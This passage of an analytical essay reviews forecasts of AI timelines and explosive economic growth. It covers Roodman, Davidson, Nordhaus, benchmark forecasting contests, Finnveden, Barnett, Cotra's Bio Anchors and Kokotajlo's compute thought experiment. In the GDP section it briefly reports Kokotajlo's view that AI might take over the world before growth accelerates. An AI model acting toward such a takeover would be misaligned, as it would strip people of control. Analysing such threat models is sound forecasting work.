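Y is world output, s measures how strongly output feeds back into growth, and δ is a small constant gain or loss. B is the scale effect. The economy grows at a steady rate if B is zero, and a bigger economy grows faster if B is positive. In Roodman's preferred fit to data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half.

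The economic reason for a positive B is that many people can use the same idea at once. In Roodman's example, labour, capital, skills and technology each start at 1 unit and together produce 1 unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Twice as many workers and factories would double output by themselves, and better technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises from 4 to 36.

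A curve of this kind reaches infinity on a finite date. The median date in Roodman's preferred fit is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Including older data, or using annual instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950, gives medians from 2041 to 2073. He did not expect infinite output, since new ideas take time to spread and energy is limited. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulation produced a collapse instead of an explosion. He concluded that the economy's long-run path is unstable, and that if growth takes off again, AI is the most plausible cause.

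Unlike most long-range forecasts, this one implies growth rates for the present. Ignoring the shocks, the growth rate in any year is about 1/(B × the number of years left before the explosion). With an explosion in 2047, that gives 6.5% for 2019 and about 8% for 2025. The world economy grew by about 3% in both years. On the model's median path, output in 2025 is more than 50% higher than in 2019, but actual output rose by a little under 20%.

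Slow growth over those six years is only weak evidence against the model, because the model allows for large shocks. A rough calculation from Roodman's published estimates gives about a one in six chance of growth that slow. The older evidence is worse for the model. Roodman himself reported that growth since 1960 had fallen further and further short of the model's predictions, which would be very unlikely if the shocks were independent, as the model assumes. The model's main weakness was therefore known before anyone could test its forecast.

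A related forecast has already reached its date. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same type of curve to 2,000 years of population figures and projected that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The choice of day was evidently a joke. The curve fitted the past well, but population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. On the forecast date, a little over eight billion people were alive.

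### Whether AI could restart the acceleration

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, suggests why the curve stopped fitting. He defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate.

Before about 1880, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then families in the richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose. Extra output made people richer instead of more numerous, which broke the loop, and growth in income per person in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year. AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, because companies could use their income to build more AI systems. Davidson found that when he added this assumption to standard growth models, most of them produced explosive growth.

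Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that someone develops sufficiently advanced AI in time by a chance of more than one third that growth then explodes. In an appendix he puts the chance at about 30%. Economists in a survey he cites were much more sceptical. They expected income per person to grow by about 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. But the survey did not mention AI or the long-run acceleration of growth.

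Davidson found several objections partly convincing, including one about bottlenecks. If AI does 90% of the work at no cost but people must still do the other 10%, which is essential, everyone can move to that remaining work. Output then rises tenfold, but growth stops until someone automates more. He replied that developers might eventually automate every essential task, and that even partial automation could raise growth for a time.

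Davidson, like nearly everyone else, forecast a normal world economy up to 2026. Roodman's model implied that growth should already be about 7%, so Davidson built a version that starts from the actual growth rate of recent decades, which delays the explosion by about 40 years. He also thought economic data made explosive growth unlikely within 20 years.

He did suggest an earlier sign, a sector that grows by 30% a year or more and could come to make up most of the economy. Manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the British economy before the Industrial Revolution showed up in national output. AI companies now easily meet the growth condition. OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in 2024 and more than tripled in 2025. But that revenue, which Sacra estimates at $40 billion for July 2026, is only about 0.03% of world output, and many small industries have grown quickly and then levelled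 off. The revenue figures are slight evidence for Davidson's argument.

### Counting the years without success

Davidson (2021) had used a much simpler method a few months earlier in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He asked what someone should believe about AGI if they knew only how long researchers had been trying to build it without success. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

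Davidson's calculation starts from a rule by the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed N times in a row and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(N + 2). Davidson counted each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the usual starting date for AI research, as one attempt. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the following year is 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × 67/68 and so on, or about 0.8, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

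Davidson rejected this result because the rule gives a probability of 1/2 when there have been no failures, so someone using it in 1956 would have put a 50% chance on AGI within a year. He replaced the 2 in the formula with a larger number, X, which makes the chance of success 1/X in the first year and about half within the first X years. He estimated that X was between 100 and 1,000, based on ambitious technologies that scientists had seriously tried to build. With X at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to 4%.

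He also counted attempts by the growth in total research effort or in the computation used for AI. Both were rising quickly, so the years up to 2036 would contain more attempts than the same number of earlier years.

| What counts as an attempt | Low first-attempt chance | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A percentage increase in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
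| A percentage increase in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The entries are chances of AGI by 2036. Davidson combined these approaches using weights he set by intuition, allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and estimated a chance of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

With X at 300, the calendar-year version gives a probability of 6/369, or 1.6%, that AGI arrives in the six years from 2021 to the end of 2026. Laplace's original rule gives 6/71, or 8.5%. No program has yet met Davidson's definition of AGI. The lower forecast gave that outcome a probability of 0.984 and Laplace's rule gave it 0.915, a ratio of about 1.08 to 1. Someone who thought the two rules equally likely to be right in 2021 should now give the lower one a probability of 52%.

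Forecasts of 1% and 5% are even harder to tell apart. If the event doesn't happen, that favours the 1% forecast by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04 to 1. It would take about 73 independent forecasts of this kind, all for events that didn't happen, to favour the more cautious model by 20 to 1. If the event had happened, that one case would have favoured the bolder model by 5 to 1.

Six more years without AGI also change the priors very little, lowering the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370. The calendar-year rule counts only whether AGI has arrived, so it gives the same answer whether AI systems made no progress in those years or began solving open problems in mathematics. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for people to adjust for evidence of progress, so quoting the 8% today as a forecast leaves out that step.

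### Tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) asked what the economy would look like if computing were about to cause a sharp and lasting acceleration, which he called a "singularity," and whether American data looked like that. He did not estimate a date directly.

According to Nordhaus, the key question is how easily computing can substitute for other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, cheap computers become less important as they multiply, because people and other inputs remain scarce. If it is above 1, computers account for a growing share of production. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reproduces an example with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and technical progress that makes capital 10% more effective each year. In this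 example, growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays the same.

A simplified version shows why. If capital receives a share θ of income, and investment keeps the capital stock growing as fast as output, then growth is 10% × θ/(1 − θ). Growth is 5% when capital receives a third of income, 10% when it receives half, and 30% when it receives three quarters. Since the elasticity is above 1, θ keeps rising as capital becomes more effective, and growth rises with it. A rising capital share and faster productivity growth would therefore be signs of an approaching singularity.

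Nordhaus listed six such predictions in an early version of the paper, and the data contradicted four of them. Davidson counts seven tests in the published version. Five gave no sign of an approaching singularity, and simple extrapolation of the other two put it around 2100. Data on the information technology sector alone were slightly more favourable, but still did not point to explosive growth within a few decades.

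The data ended in 2014, before language models existed as products, so the tests can't show whether language models have changed anything, though they could be repeated with current figures. One of the required conditions is clearly still absent. Explosive growth in the simplified example needs capital to receive about three quarters of national income, but workers in the United States still receive more than half. Nordhaus's conclusion has held up so far, but it covers most of a century, and a forecast of a singularity in 2040 would not have been contradicted yet either.

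### What had happened to growth by 2026

In the 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo predicted that AI would have no detectable effect on GDP by 2024 and would not have sped up world growth by 2026. World output grew by a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025, much as it had before. The accounts for 2026 are not yet complete, but both predictions look right.

The claim about 2024 depends on what counts as an effect. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not the AI it runs proves useful. If companies in a $30 trillion economy spend $100 billion more on data centres than the year before, and half of the increase buys imported equipment, growth rises by about 0.17 percentage points, because imports don't count towards GDP. If spending stays at the higher level the next year, it contributes nothing to growth. Investment in computing equipment and data centres contributed visibly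 to American growth in 2025. It was smaller in 2024, when its effect on the world economy was hard to see.

If AI cut the time needed for tasks that make up a fifth of all work by a quarter, productivity, or output per hour of work, would eventually rise by about 5%. Spread over ten years, that is half a percentage point a year, which is often less than the ordinary fluctuations in productivity growth. American productivity grew faster in 2024 and 2025 than it did on average in the 2010s. The improvement began in 2023, when few businesses had done much with language models, so AI can't be the whole explanation and may be only a small part of it.

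On their own, Kokotajlo's two claims were easy, since any mainstream economic forecast for 2026 would have agreed with them. They are more impressive alongside his technology forecasts, because he expected capable assistants, huge training runs and hundreds of millions of users, but no change in world growth. Some people who foresaw rapid AI progress would have assumed that faster growth would follow immediately. He later explained that growth does not begin to accelerate in the story because systems short of AGI need a long time to become products and transform the economy.

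### Whether GDP is the right thing to watch

Kokotajlo had already made a more general objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), arguing that forecasters relied too much on world output. Cotra had defined transformative AI by a tenfold acceleration in world growth, assuming people used the software wherever it was profitable. Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Kokotajlo also calculated that Roodman's median of 2047 implied transformative AI around 2037, but warned against using Roodman's curve that way and thought Roodman would agree.

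His main reason was that AI might take over the world before GDP accelerates. He thought that probably less than a year would pass between AGI and an explosion in what AI could do. Businesses would have little time to reorganise around the new systems, and statisticians even less to measure the results. On this view, growth would still be slow shortly before a takeover, so slow growth would not mean that a takeover was far off.

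GDP can also miss improvements that have already happened. If AI makes legal advice almost free, people may get far more of it while spending less, so it counts for less in GDP. When a reader objected to his use of world GDP, Kokotajlo agreed that GDP in the most technologically advanced countries was a better measure, because growth would accelerate there first, but he thought most of his points still applied.

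Economists can reply that slow growth is more than a measurement delay. GDP includes all kinds of work, including work that AI does badly. If growth stays normal while AI passes harder and harder tests, the most likely reason is that some essential tasks still need people, which matters for forecasts of when AI will replace human workers. Economists also don't have to wait for GDP, because Nordhaus's tests use wages, productivity, and the price and quantity of capital. Davidson expected these to give more warning than output, though less than the AI industry's revenue.

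The reply works better against the view that AI has already transformed the economy unnoticed than against Kokotajlo's argument about the order of events. Some economists also expect long delays. Davidson cites one of them, Erik Brynjolfsson, for the suggestion that economic effects can lag decades behind the best available technology. If that is right, growth figures for 2026 partly reflect the technology of much earlier years and are a poor guide to what the newest systems can do. Benchmark scores measure those systems directly, and forecasters can check predictions about the scores within a year or two.

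## How well did people who forecast benchmark scores in 2021 do?

In August 2021, the month Kokotajlo posted his scenario, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, published forecasts of how AI would score on four standard tests over the next four years. The forecasters had small cash incentives and used data and their own judgment, without a formal model of AI progress. They expected much slower progress on the language-model tests than occurred.

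### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt's research group recruited the forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 took part. Forecasters of this kind look at how often similar things have happened before, extend trends and compare expert opinions, usually on geopolitical questions. For each test, they gave a probability distribution for the best score that any AI system would have reached by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The four tests were:

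- MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests
- MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level
- Something Something v2, which tests whether a program can recognise what is happening in a video
- a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in which someone has altered the pictures to fool the program

The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt thought this was wildly fast. He wrote that he would be "super-impressed" by a system that solved 80% of the problems, and he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%.

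### What happened by June 2022

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the four questions independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. The questions weren't independent, since both misses came from better language models, so the misses count somewhat less against the forecasters.

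The MATH result depended heavily on timing. Google announced its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. If it had done so a day later, the best score on record would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked too high. The forecast of 21% for June 2023 would have been far too low whatever the closing date, since the best score was 69.6%. The forecast for 2025 was 52%, and by then a model had solved 97.3% of a 500-problem selection from MATH.

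Steinhardt considered whether he had run a poor contest. The prize for each test was $5,000, split over four yearly questions, and the average forecaster earned about $20 a question. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which made some of them look more certain than they were. Eli Lifland, a contestant who later checked some of Spicer's grades for the 2021 scenario, complained about the limit and thought it might have caused the miss on MMLU. He hadn't reached the limit on MATH, where he called his own forecast quite poor and thought the result would almost certainly have exceeded his 95th percentile under any interface.

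Forecasters with better pay and a better interface also underestimated progress. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, and they could draw any distribution they liked. They gave only about a one in four chance that it would be higher than the score Google reached in June 2022.

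Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, though he had no registered forecasts to confirm this. At least one person had told his group that the MATH benchmark was pointless because its problems were so far beyond any model. MATH's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models.

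That was a reasonable reading of the data, but the better methods arrived within eighteen months. Google trained a large language model further on mathematical text, prompted it to write out its steps, and took the most common answer from many attempts. Kokotajlo had predicted that models would write out their steps, but he expected the technique to still disappoint developers in 2024, so he probably wouldn't have forecast 50% on MATH for 2022 either. His scenario gives no benchmark scores, so it can't be scored against the Hypermind forecasts.

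### Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023

After the first results, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of what the top MATH and MMLU scores would be in June 2023. He made them in a one-hour meeting of his research group, which he describes in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, posted in July 2022. The group listed considerations, looked up relevant facts, made first forecasts, discussed them and revised them.

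His forecasts were good. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result (86.4%, by GPT-4) fell at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict the answers to public questions, was slightly better.

The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH this time, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range, even though they had an extra month and could read Steinhardt's published reasoning. He had pointed out that their middle estimate, 72.5%, was lower than the 74.2% expected from just combining the strengths of two existing models. One Hypermind forecaster skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

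Steinhardt also checked whether the reasoning behind his forecast had been right. In 2022 he had listed ways developers might raise the MATH score, such as more training on mathematics or a larger model, and guessed how many points each would add. He could easily imagine a gain of 14 points; the actual gain was about 19. He later attributed roughly 11 of those points to GPT-4 being larger and better trained, and 8 to training it on its own worked solutions. He had forgotten that larger models usually get more data, and that a new model can be worse in some respects than its predecessor.

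This method is close to how Kokotajlo wrote the scenario, except that Steinhardt added numbers and a range. Two results are too few to establish that the method works, as Steinhardt said himself, and he was forecasting only one year ahead, just after a surprise that had led everyone to expect more. On a longer-range question, the Metaculus forecasters still underestimated the pace of progress. After Minerva, their estimate for when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad moved from ten years away to seven, but it happened in three.

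### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a larger contest that began in June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict a wide range of global risks and try to change one another's minds. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's announcement of its scoring report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

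Steinhardt had assessed the AI forecasts two years earlier, before the 2024 scores were known. The tournament asked about MATH and MMLU scores in 2024 and 2030, and he compared its 2024 forecasts with more recent estimates from Metaculus. He thought the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters were both too cautious, the superforecasters more so. He ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the AI experts, the superforecasters and finally the Hypermind forecasters.

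The results confirmed his view of the tournament. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
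| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the rapid improvement of language models produced all four, so the evidence is closer in strength to one or two independent results. Both groups were wrong about the Olympiad by a wide margin. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems earned perfect scores there in July 2026.

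Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters weren't poor forecasters in general. Neither group was simply pessimistic about technology, since both expected far more progress than occurred in making hydrogen from renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Forecasters hadn't always underestimated AI, either. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that people had expected faster progress than occurred. The large errors after that date were mostly about language models' abilities.

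Individual participants in the tournament were also less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat trend extension. This result covers every subject in the tournament, and the rules benefited from questions about rare events that never happened. The result raises the question of how well trend extension had worked for language models.

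### Finnveden's curves

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden used the eight versions of GPT-3 that Brown and colleagues had trained to project how much better a larger model would do if the same trend continued. He sorted their test results into 11 categories, including translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension, and rescaled each so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best score he thought possible.

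He plotted the scores against each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. He didn't plot them directly against model size because OpenAI had trained all eight versions on the same amount of text, far more than the small ones needed. He then used published scaling laws, formulas that relate loss to model size and data, to work out how much compute a developer would need to reach a given loss.

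Finnveden fitted both straight lines against the logarithm of the loss and sigmoids, which are S-shaped curves that level off near the maximum. He thought the sigmoid was the more sensible middle guess. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, which would cost around $1 billion at 2020 prices, and more likely than not no more than five or six. After allowing for better software and cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years, he guessed that reaching them would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. He expected a model with such scores to be more than good enough to automate customer service and much of a personal assistant's work, but probably not most of the economy.

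The curves held up well on average. In April 2022, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* added the results of Google's PaLM. PaLM scored above the trend on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. It was on trend in common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, and below trend in question answering and sentence completion. Its average was almost exactly on the curve. In 2023 Finnveden added GPT-4, which had published scores on only four of the tests, and its average was again on trend.

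He was cautious about claiming credit. The weighting of the tests was arbitrary, and PaLM's developers had improved their methods since GPT-3, so it was arguably a little disappointing that PaLM was only on trend for its compute. Models had also nearly solved the tests by then, and he learned more from harder ones such as MMLU.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined 36 model sizes and found the same S-shaped relation between compute and overall performance. Extending the curve by one order of magnitude of compute gave an average error of about 6 percentage points. The Hypermind forecasters missed the June 2022 scores by 10 points on MMLU and 38 on MATH. The comparison favors the curves, because Epoch AI tested them on existing models whose compute it knew, while forecasters in 2021 also had to guess how much compute future models would use.

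A 2022 finding moved forecasts earlier under Finnveden's method and later under Cotra's. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers had been building models that were too large and training them on too little text. With a better balance, the same compute produced a better model, so the curves reached any given score sooner. In Cotra's main anchors, however, the model has to be about as large as a brain, and the finding meant that a model of that size needed much more text. When Finnveden put the change into his copy of Bio Anchors, the median compute requirement rose about 300-fold. It is logically consistent for a discovery that immediately improved AI to delay transformative AI in the model if transformative AI needs as many parameters as a brain has synapses, but the result is a good reason to doubt that it does.

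### Barnett's line

In *Forecasting progress in language models* (October 2021), Matthew Barnett measured progress by how well a program predicts text. He used entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip, while a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits because its flips are easier to predict.

In the early 1950s the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English has an entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Barnett treated 0.6 as human-level performance for a language model. At 5.6 characters per word, this is equivalent to choosing each word from about ten equally likely options.

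He collected the record results on eight collections of text, fitted a straight line to each set of results over time, and calculated when each line would reach 0.6. The dates ranged from November 2021, two weeks after his post, to 2035. In one version of the calculation, the median was June 2022 and the mean was December 2024. He summarized the forecast as the mid-2020s, with substantial uncertainty, and stressed that it wasn't his own view. But he thought anyone who rejected it should propose an alternative, since it is easy to say that a trend will slow down without giving a reason.

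Barnett's date looks good, because by 2025 language models wrote fluent English, held conversations and did a good deal of programming, a job he had mentioned as a candidate for automation. His threshold looks much worse. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* reports two experiments in which relatively small language models predicted the next piece of text better than people did, so software had passed people on Barnett's measure while it was still bad at many things that people find easy. Barnett had seen part of the problem, because GPT-3 already beat Shannon's higher estimate, which came from human guessers. That is partly why he used the lower one. The crossing dates were spread over more than thirteen years, so his success also depended partly on which average he chose.

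### Which judgment did well

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from Steinhardt's contests that it matters who makes the forecast. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated (their probabilities more closely matched how often things happened), while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasts for 2025 were mostly close.

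Most organised human forecasts in 2021 and 2022 were too cautious about language models, even when the forecasters had strong records and money at stake. Superforecasters, for example, gave the Olympiad result only a 2.3% chance. Informal judgment alone therefore doesn't explain Kokotajlo's success. Like the forecasters who did better, he knew in detail how developers were improving language models and was willing to believe that the improvement would continue.

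The review also recommends using accuracy on near-term questions to decide how much weight to give people's longer forecasts. The tournament's results give little basis for doing this so far. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate participants had been by 2025 and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about the long run as much as everyone else.

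## How much of the scenario came from the models, and which was closer where they overlap?

Kokotajlo drew on Ajeya Cotra's model when he wrote the 2021 scenario, so the story and the best-known timeline model were not independent forecasts. In the 2025 chapter, he says that for falling costs he is "basically just using Ajeya's forecast", but he expects cheaper computation and better algorithms to arrive about 50% faster than Cotra did, and companies to spend a little less. He told Collier that he arrived at models with trillions of parameters by looking at Cotra's work and extending the recent growth in model size.

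This was the sort of thing he meant when he later called the trends and models the skeleton of the story. The description fits the costs and sizes better than the products, because Bio Anchors does not forecast products. But some of the products also go back to an essay he wrote about Cotra's model five months before the scenario.

### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (OOM stands for order of magnitude), Kokotajlo (2021) took up the hardest input to Cotra's Bio Anchors report, the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. He listed his disagreements with the report and dropped those that barely moved the date. The compute requirement mattered much more than, for example, the price of computation. He thought there was a 50% chance that computation would keep getting cheaper at its historical pace, but he estimated that even certainty about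 this would move Cotra's median only to about 2045.

To make the requirement easier to think about, he turned the question round. Suppose that in 2016 a "Compute Fairy" made every computer 10¹² times faster, with memory to match. DeepMind used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft, and OpenAI used a similar amount on GPT-3. In the imaginary world each could spend 10³⁵. Kokotajlo described five things that developers might then have built by the end of 2020:

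- OmegaStar, a program like AlphaStar but the size of a human brain, which learns thousands of video games, predicts text from the whole internet and chats with billions of people
- Amp(GPT-7), a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, arranged in a bureaucracy that searches the web, checks facts and leaves notes for its future self
- Crystal Nights, a simulated world in which creatures evolve intelligence
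- Skunkworks, an engineering system that tests huge numbers of designs in detailed simulations
- Neuromorph, a search through simulated brains based on rough scans of a real one

Kokotajlo calculated the budget for Neuromorph from the computation needed to simulate a brain in detail, which is about 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, or at most 10²⁵ FLOP for a simulated year. Running 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains for a year each takes 10¹⁰ simulated years, and so 10³⁵ FLOP. Crystal Nights did not fit the budget. Cotra had estimated that evolution took 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the designers would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo suggested starting with large-brained land animals and rewarding them for solving puzzles.

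Kokotajlo then asked how likely it was that transformative AI would appear in this world by the end of 2020, or in other words, whether 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough with 2020 methods. Cotra's distribution implied about 50%. Kokotajlo answered 90%, and said he would have answered 99% if he had ignored other people's disagreement.

Raising the probability that the requirement is below 10³⁵ from 50% to 80%, with the increase spread in proportion to Cotra's existing probabilities, multiplies all her probabilities below that level by 1.6. The new median falls shortly after 2040, when Cotra's original probability reaches about 31%. Raising the figure to 90% moves the median only a little earlier. The essay's argument therefore accounts for about ten of the twenty years between Cotra's median and his own.

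To get from 2040 to 2030, Kokotajlo also had to think that far less compute might be enough. In the comments he wrote that transformative AI would probably arrive by 2030 if eight orders of magnitude more than the largest runs of 2020, or about 10³¹ FLOP, was enough. His rates of progress make this affordable, because a dollar would buy 100 times more effective compute every five years, and so 10,000 times more by 2030. A run of that size would then cost about $10 billion, compared with about $1 million for the runs of 2020. At the rates Cotra assumed for her medium-horizon anchor, the same run would cost about $200 billion.

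### Objections to the thought experiment

Some readers objected that the essay gave no reason to think 10²⁹ FLOP would be enough, because Kokotajlo had designed his five projects to use up 10³⁵. The reply was that anyone who becomes less confident that very large amounts of compute are needed has to move that probability somewhere, and some of it goes to small amounts. This is correct, and the shift produces a median shortly after 2040. But a median of 2030 depends heavily on how much probability belongs near 10²⁹, which the reply does not settle.

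Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked why nobody had yet simulated a nematode, which has only 302 neurons, if simulated brains were such a promising route. By the essay's figures, the search would cost about $3. Kokotajlo answered that Neuromorph would not copy a particular animal, and that a worm is harder to simulate neuron for neuron because its genes can specify each cell separately. Shah also objected more generally that engineers seldom improve much on evolution's designs, and that reproducing evolution's design might take more than 10³⁵ FLOP.

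Another reviewer complained that figures such as 100 million calls to a model sound enormous, but readers can't tell from them what the resulting system could do. Kokotajlo conceded that he had described how developers would train the systems and left readers to draw their own conclusions. He said he had left out the arguments from scaling laws to save space, and was also uneasy about publishing sketches of AGI designs. He later put about a 20% chance on the scaling trends levelling off within the next six or so orders of magnitude. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the trends had mostly held as of early 2026.

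Grok 4 allows a rough test of the low end. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2025. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, that run was worth about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, six orders of magnitude above AlphaStar. Transformative AI has not followed, which is evidence against the view that 10²⁹ would probably be enough. Kokotajlo told a reader that Cotra's projections reached the full twelve orders of magnitude, or 10³⁵ FLOP, around 2050. If growth continues at the recent rate of about 14 times a year, developers would get there around 2030 and could test the disagreement about 10³⁵ some twenty years sooner.

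The essay also contains early versions of the scenario's AI systems. Amp(GPT-7) writes notes to itself and splits tasks among many calls, as the bureaucracies of the 2024 and 2025 chapters do. OmegaStar learns many games while also learning from text, and one of its games is to keep people chatting. The scenario's Diplomacy system and the 2026 companion that plays video games with its user are smaller versions of it. The bureaucracies were the scenario's best technical forecast, since developers did build something like them. Its worst was that developers would train their agents mainly on games, which they did not do.

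### Whether the intuition came first

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of letting Cotra's late date guide its funding, and asked people who had been there to correct him. One commenter asked whether he valued Kokotajlo's work on short timelines, given that Kokotajlo saw it as building on Cotra's. The commenter remembered a 2022 talk in which Kokotajlo argued for ten-year timelines and said he stood on her shoulders. Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw his work as building on hers.

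Another commenter denied this, writing that Kokotajlo's models were "obviously not building on Cotra's thing" and that giving her the credit was odd. Kokotajlo replied that he had gone through her spreadsheet, changed each input to a value he thought more correct, and got a median of about 2030.

Yudkowsky took this as an admission. He argued that if the same spreadsheet can produce 2030 or 2050, the forecaster must start with an intuition and then look for inputs that match it. Kokotajlo remembered the reverse, saying that playing with the model had shifted his intuitions, though he found it hard to say how much. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, but described the model as a tool for expressing and refining his intuitions, and sometimes for changing them.

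Yudkowsky thought that no sound argument could rest on Cotra's estimates, including an argument for short timelines. Others compared the model to the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy. Its answers can range from a thousand to 100 million, but that doesn't show that the equation is wrong. On this view, Cotra's mistake was in the numbers she entered.

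Kokotajlo's writing from 2021 supports part of his account. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* shows that he used the spreadsheet to find out which disagreements mattered, and that he learned the price of computation made little difference, which he might not have guessed. He would have had no need to learn this if he had only wanted an earlier date. But he replaced Cotra's 50% with 90% by imagining the five projects and judging them. The spreadsheet converted that judgment into a date but could not check it.

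Yudkowsky's argument is strong against anyone who offers the 2030 result as independent evidence for short timelines. It is weaker as an account of how Kokotajlo reached his view, because someone can honestly use a flexible model to work out what a belief implies. But Kokotajlo had claimed more for Cotra's framework than that, comparing it to a climate model and simpler methods to extending a graph of past temperatures. He thought that everyone should derive their timelines from some variation on it, and that it assumed almost nothing, since a person who thought data was the bottleneck could enter a higher compute requirement. Because the framework was so flexible, it could not be used to choose between Cotra's date and his.

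The commenter who denied the influence was probably talking about Kokotajlo's models in general. As a claim about the 2021 scenario, the denial is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's note in the 2025 chapter. It is more plausible for the sequence from chatbots to agents, although Cotra had also suggested in 2020 that developers might string short steps of reasoning together.

### Falling costs from 2020 to 2025

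The 2025 chapter contains the only calculation in the scenario that can be compared directly with Cotra's. In the story, better methods have cut the compute needed to train a giant model tenfold since 2020, and compute has become ten times cheaper, so a model that would have cost $1 billion to train in 2020 costs $10 million.

Kokotajlo described these figures as Cotra's but about 50% faster, which is accurate for the anchors on which Cotra expected the quickest progress. She had the price of computation halving every 2.5 years, which makes it four times cheaper over five years. If progress is 50% faster, the price halves every 20 months and computation becomes eight times cheaper. Her shortest halving time for algorithms was two years, which gives a factor of 5.7 over five years, or 13 if progress is 50% faster. The product of 8 and 13 is a little over 100, which Kokotajlo presumably rounded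 to ten times ten.

The gains below are the factors by which each cost fell between 2020 and 2025. The measured row is based on algorithms improving threefold and hardware becoming 35% to 60% more cost-effective each year.

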